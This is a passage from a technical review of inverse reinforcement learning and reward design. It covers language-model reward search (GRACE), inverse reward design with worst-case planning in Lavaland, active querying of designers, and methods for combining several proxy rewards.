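   where D is the discriminator from adversarial IRL, with r in place of its learned function g. A function scores well if it gives high rewards to the demonstrator's states and low rewards to the rest.
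3. The system picks some of the fitter functions and shows the language model their code, along with states they scored badly. The model writes revised versions, and the system keeps the best.
4. If necessary, the system trains an agent on the best function, adds the agent's behaviour to the "other states", and repeats the search.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of small gridworlds in which an agent follows instructions. With eight demonstrations per task, the reward functions ranked the demonstrator's states above all others, even in data the search had not used. The team then trained new agents. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

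| Task | Success with true reward | Success with GRACE | Success with GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Several tasks with one reward function | 95% | 92% | 31% |

In BabyAI, the search found accurate rewards without step 4, so it trained no agents. A reward could therefore get a perfect fitness score and still be hard to learn from. In the matching-door task, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. In the two-door task, agents trained on an early version of the reward got stuck even though it was correct. They learned the task after the language model rewrote the reward to rise steadily along the demonstrations.

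Many programs could separate eight demonstrations from other behaviour, and the language model's bias towards likely tasks helps to choose among them. This bias acts like the prior in Bayesian IRL, except that nobody has written it down. The team also gave the system some information about the tasks by counting only the last state of each demonstration as a success. They invented three tasks, including the matching door, to check that the language model was not relying on published solutions. GRACE's weak result on the matching door is a reason for caution, but it is only one task.

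A person can read a reward function written as code and reject it if it fits for the wrong reason. This gets harder when the state is a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid, agents with GRACE's reward scored about 5,900 at best, compared with 6,500 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations.

### Giving an inferred reward to a limited learner

Even a perfectly inferred reward may be the wrong one to give a bounded learner. This is an inference from the results on reward search; the IRL papers do not report it. The observer's score compares the demonstrator with the behavioural model and does not account for the learner's limits. In the table of three rewards, for example, the short-sighted learner chooses at random when given the true reward.

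The Fish-or-Bait experiment gives a more realistic case. Suppose an expert who already knows how to fish demonstrates the task, and an observer correctly infers that the expert assigns fish and worms the same values as Sorg's designer does. If these values are used as the reward for a new agent with 30,000 steps to learn and act, it will keep eating worms, whereas the best reward would lead it to fish. The designer would have to give the new agent a different reward from the expert's to make it behave like the expert.

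With only 20,000 steps, the learner should not imitate the expert at all, because it has too little time to benefit from learning to fish.

A designer can avoid the problem by using the inferred reward as the objective and searching separately for the reward to give the learner. *EvIL* does this but considers only shaping, which may exclude the best reward for a limited learner. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports settings in which shaping substantially impairs performance. An unrestricted search is also risky, because any error in the inferred reward becomes an error in the objective.

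### Inferring goals from an agent whose reward came from search

In the second inference, an observer applies IRL to an agent whose designer found its reward function by search. At best, the observer recovers the agent's reward function, which may differ from the designer's objective.

Suppose the observer watches a Fish-or-Bait agent with a horizon of 20,000 steps and the best reward function for that horizon. If the observer knew exactly how the agent learns and could watch it as often as necessary, they might correctly infer that it has a large positive reward for worms and a large negative one for fish. But the designer values one fish as much as 25 worms. More data would only make the observer more certain about the agent's reward.

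Watching a second agent, with a horizon of 30,000 steps, could add to the confusion, because the signs of its best reward are the reverse of the first agent's. The two agents have the same designer, environment and learning algorithm, so an observer might wrongly assume that they share a reward and combine their behaviour to narrow it down.

A wrong behavioural model can even lead to the designer's objective by accident. In the earlier example, the agent believes the two actions have swapped effects, so the designer rewards it for being in A to make it go to B. An observer who knew about the false belief would correctly infer that the agent wants to be in A. One who assumed accurate beliefs would wrongly infer that the agent wants to be in B, which is what the designer wants. This works because the search made the agent behave as the designer wanted. It fails for the Fish-or-Bait agent with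 20,000 steps, whose behaviour is a compromise between the designer's objective and the time it takes to learn.

Whether the agent reward is enough depends on why the observer wants it. If evolution shaped people's desires because they helped people to reproduce, as Singh and colleagues suggest, IRL applied to people would recover at most those desires. An assistant that serves people needs to know what they want, not what would maximise their number of descendants. But someone investigating what a company built an agent to do needs to know the designer's objective.

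To infer the designer's objective, the observer has to explain the search as well as the behaviour, by working out which objectives would make this reward the best one for this agent in the time it had. Observing one agent may not be enough, because a designer who disliked fish might also penalise catching them. Observing agents with different horizons could be enough, because Sorg's designer rewards catching fish at longer horizons, while a designer who dislikes fish would have no reason to do so at any horizon.

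## Can a designed reward be read as evidence of what its designer wants?

An observer can sometimes read an agent's reward function directly, for example when the observer is the agent itself. The function still may not reveal the designer's objective, because designers make mistakes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants. They infer the objective from the proxy and the environment in which the designer tested it.

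In one example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava, its reward function gives the lava an arbitrary value. But a robot designed to take the test environment into account could infer that Alice would have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava.

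Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Hadfield-Menell argued that a written reward probably contains a lot of information about the true one, since the field settled on reward functions as a way to communicate goals.

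### A model of the designer

In the optimal reward problem, the designer knows the objective and may deliberately choose a different reward because the agent is limited. Inverse reward design instead assumes a limited designer, who tries to solve the optimal reward problem for the training environment but succeeds only approximately.

Let J_R(R̃) be the return, measured by the true reward R, of an agent that runs on the proxy R̃ in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes R̃ rises exponentially with this return:

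P(R̃ | R) = exp(β J_R(R̃)) / Z(R)

Z(R) = Σ exp(β J_R(R′)), summing over every proxy R′ the designer could have written

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, not how reliably the agent chooses actions. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(R | R̃) ∝ P(R) × exp(β J_R(R̃)) / Z(R)

Suppose the agent in the two-state task starts in A and plans perfectly. Suppose also that the designer can write only two proxy rewards, one that gives 1 per step in A and one that gives 1 per step in B. Let β = 0.2.

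| True reward | Return with the A proxy | Return with the B proxy | Chance of writing the B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in A | 10 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 per step in B | 0 | 9 | 86% |
| 5 per step in both | 50 | 50 | 50% |

If the three true rewards were equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees the B proxy should give them probabilities of 9%, 57% and 33%.

The observer also needs to know what kind of agent the designer had in mind. For example, if the designer wrote the A proxy for the earlier agent with swapped beliefs, the proxy would be evidence that the designer wants the agent in B. The model allows for such an agent, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their experiments that the designer expects a nearly optimal agent.

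*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment. Knowing the environment then doesn't help explain what the designer left out.

### Why the calculation is hard

Z(R) corrects for true rewards under which every behaviour looks good. Without it, the third reward in the table would get a probability above 99.9%, only because its returns are large. Dividing by Z(R) removes this advantage, since the designer would have done equally well under that reward with the other proxy.

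To calculate Z(R), the observer has to know how the agent would behave with every proxy the designer could have written. Each proxy means solving a separate planning problem, and the number of proxies grows as quickly as the number of points in a grid search. If the weights can take any value, the sum over proxies becomes an integral.

Bayesian methods often avoid such sums because the constant that makes the final probabilities add up to 1 is the same for every candidate reward, so it cancels when an algorithm compares two candidates. But Z(R) differs between candidates, so it does not cancel. Statisticians call problems with both kinds of constant doubly intractable.

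Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One estimates Z(R) from a random sample of proxies, and they find that adding the candidate R itself to the sample helps.

The other turns the proxy into imagined demonstrations:

1. Plan with the proxy in the training environment, and record the average feature counts, φ_proxy, of the resulting behaviour.
2. Pretend that the designer provided β demonstrations with those feature counts.
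3. Run maximum entropy IRL on them.

If w stands for the weights of a candidate reward, the result is:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × ( exp(w · φ_proxy) / Σ exp(w · φ(path)) )^β, summing over all paths

The fraction is the maximum entropy probability of a path with those feature counts, and raising it to the power β has the same effect as observing that path β times. Trusting the designer more is therefore equivalent to having seen more demonstrations. The approximation compares the proxy's behaviour with all possible paths instead of with the behaviour that other proxies would have produced.

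In the earlier example with two moves, a weight of 1.39 made the agent end an average of 1.6 moves in B. If the designer writes that weight as a proxy and all weights are equally likely beforehand, 1.39 is also the most probable true weight. It is about 1.5 times as probable as a weight of 0 when β = 1 and 47 times when β = 10.

### What the training environment leaves open

If the training environment contains no lava, the agent's lava count is 0 whichever proxy it uses. R's weight on lava is always multiplied by 0, so it drops out of both exp(β J_R(R̃)) and Z(R). Seeing the proxy therefore doesn't change the observer's beliefs about lava, even if the proxy gives lava a definite weight.

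The same happens when two features always occur together. Suppose two sensors recognise the target and never disagree in training. A weight of 1 on the first sensor and 0 on the second then produces the same behaviour as the reverse. The observer learns only that the two weights add up to 1.

An agent can use this uncertainty to plan cautiously. Suppose a new environment adds a state C to the two-state task, and the agent thinks C's reward is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The agent starts in A and can reach B by a short route, with one step in C, or by a long route, with two extra steps in A. It then stays in B.

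| Reward in C | Return, short route | Return, long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.9 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

An agent that takes the proxy literally, and so assigns C a reward of 0, chooses the short route. An agent that maximises its expected return does the same, because the average reward for C is also 0. An agent that plans for the worst case chooses the long route, because its worst-case return is 7.3, compared with −0.9 for the short route.

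*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same contrast with a reward learned by Bayesian IRL. An agent in a gridworld could reach its goal faster by crossing one tile whose reward was very uncertain. Using the average reward, the agent valued crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2. When it used the average minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went round.

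Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible weights and plan for the worst of them. They compare two versions:

best path = arg max over paths of min over w of w · φ(path)

best path = arg max over paths of Σ min over w of w · φ(s), summing over the states s on the path

The second is more pessimistic, because the worst case can differ at every step. It was also much more robust in their tests. They suggest the first was less robust because it needs a single sampled reward that is bad for every kind of terrain at once, which a limited sample may not contain.

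Worst-case planning also needs a reference point that counts as 0 under every sampled reward. Suppose option 1 is better than option 2 by 10 under one sampled reward and worse by 1 under another. If option 2 is the reference point, option 1 has a worst case of −1 and the agent chooses option 2. If option 1 is the reference point, option 2 has a worst case of −10 and the agent chooses option 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The average feature counts from training worked best, probably because their training and test maps were similar.

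### The Lavaland experiment

They tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld based on Alice's robot. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the target. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One version included a separate feature for lava, which was always 0 in training. The other had two sensors that agreed in training, but in the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that followed the proxy literally often drove into lava, whereas one that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided it. In the two-sensor version, the robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors identified.

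In the harder versions, the robot had no lava feature. It saw only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and wrote a proxy in one of two ways:

- fitting a linear reward to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains;
- training a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and rewarding the labels.

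Many sets of 50 weights give similar rewards to the three known terrains but very different rewards to lava, so the robot can be uncertain about lava without having a concept of it. With the linear reward, inverse reward design compared with the literal robot about as well as it did in the simple versions. Every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier has to give each lava square one of the three labels, so there is a good chance that it labels at least one square as the target.

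These results show that the inference produces uncertainty in the right places, but the designer was simulated. In the simple versions, the proxy was a random set of weights. One conference reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) recommended acceptance but asked to see the method on a real problem with a reward designed by a person.

### Limits of the method

Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. In the task with state C, the cautious agent gives up 9.8 in reward if C's reward turns out to be 10. The agent would lose more reward in a world where unfamiliar things are common and mostly harmless.

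*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which lists inverse reward design among earlier defences, also avoids relying on one reward. Its method trains the agent against a set of plausible proxies, those that correlate strongly enough with the true reward. This requires an assumption about how good the proxy is, instead of a model of how the designer chose it.

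Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their method must solve many planning problems, which limits it to small environments, and that it considers only linear rewards. If the robot saw each terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, for instance, there might be no linear reward close to the true one, and more uncertainty among the wrong candidates would not help. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP about a related experiment in which a robot inferred what a person wanted from the person's orders. Giving the robot irrelevant features did little harm, but a robot that lacked important features could become confidently wrong.

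The model of the designer is also simple. In it, mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. A designer who keeps forgetting the same kind of problem would not fit this model.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving these problems. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed a way to choose the questions. In their example, Alice wants a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight in training, which is non-stop and costs $7. She does not notice that the reward has no penalty for overnight flights, and the program later buys one because it is cheaper.

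Her final reward shows only which training flight she likes best. The program could learn more by asking her to choose between two rewards that would each lead it to buy a flight she does not want, such as a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one. If she prefers the reward that leads to the $8 flight, the program learns that she dislikes overnight flights.

The system chooses the question with the highest expected information:

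information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | R) over possible true rewards R

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The second term excludes questions that Alice herself would answer at random. If two rewards produce identical behaviour, the system cannot predict her choice, so the first term is 1 bit. She also has no reason to prefer either, so the second term is 1 bit too, the terms cancel, and the question provides no information.

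Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choosing flights and moving around a grid, each with 20 features. After as few as five questions, asking about small sets of rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Larger sets did better at first because they quickly reveal the best behaviour in training, but small sets could then be used to compare the behaviours that were not best.

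In another type of question, the designer adjusted one or a few weights while the others stayed fixed. The system could use answers to questions about linear rewards to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear too, it became confident but performed badly.

The answers came from simulated designers who followed the model that the system assumed, with the same β, so real people might be harder to learn from. The questions also cannot solve Alice's lava problem. Without lava in the training environment, two rewards that differ only in their lava weight produce the same behaviour, so comparing them provides no information. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new environments.

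In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) describe a system that proposes the environment in which a revised reward would give it the most information about the objective. They asked 14 robotics experts from their institution to write rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes. Rewards written with the system's environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than those written with random or especially crowded environments. Some of the most useful environments were not crowded. One, a fairly empty road with two other cars, led to a crash.

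The system can propose only environments that its simulator can produce, so someone still has to think of putting lava in the simulator. He and Dragan note that the car could fail if it later met conditions very different from those available during development.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has a person judge behaviour instead of rewards. It trains an agent on the proxy, and the person compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy. It then corrects the proxy only for transitions that wrongly received a high reward. This focuses the person's attention on the mistakes the agent is exploiting, but a mistake that never affects the agent's behaviour in training can go unnoticed.

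### Designing a separate reward for each environment

A designer who tests a reward in several environments may fix it in one and break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combine them:

P(R | all proxies) ∝ P(R) × P(proxy 1 | R, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | R, environment 2) × …

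Averaging the proxies would not work as well. Suppose one environment contains only states A and B, and the designer gives B a reward of 10 and A a reward of 0. Another contains only B and C, and the designer gives C a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. B's average reward is 5, higher than C's reward of 1. But the behaviour in the two environments shows that the designer prefers B to A and C to B, so C should have the highest reward.

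Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who wrote rewards for a gridworld and 60 who wrote them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments. The shortfall from the best possible return in new environments was also 69.8% smaller with the combined reward. The combined reward still did better when the researchers applied inverse reward design to the single reward too, so treating rewards as evidence did not account for all of the improvement.

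The advantage was smaller in follow-up studies with a wider range of environments, where separate rewards took 25.7% less time and lost 43.6% less return. It was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five, each separate reward was about as hard to write as a joint one, and with only two, both methods were easy. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so the studies tested how well people could turn a known goal into numbers, not whether they would notice that they had forgotten something.

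### When the evidence conflicts

Multiplying probabilities works badly if one of the models behind them is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One method confidently infers that she prefers toast, and another that she prefers cake. Every candidate reward then has a very low probability under at least one method, and the product may favour a candidate that makes no sense.

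Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes behaviour instead. It simulates some paths with one reward and the rest with the other, then uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find a single reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of candidate rewards. If the agent follows the softmax policy that the method assumes, acting on any candidate is guaranteed to earn at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two original rewards.

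To provide this guarantee, Multitask Inverse Reward Design ignores some possible mistakes. In a cooking task, one reward gave 3 for cake and 0 for toast, the other gave 0 for cake and 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Cake and toast both need dough, while pasta needs flour that hasn't been made into dough. If one of the two rewards is right, the agent should make dough and then wait to find out which. But if the 3 in each reward is a mistake, Alice wants pasta and the agent should leave the flour alone. An agent using Multitask Inverse Reward Design makes the dough. With a variant that allows for separate mistakes in each weight, the agent keeps the flour, but the variant loses some of the information that the two rewards agree on.
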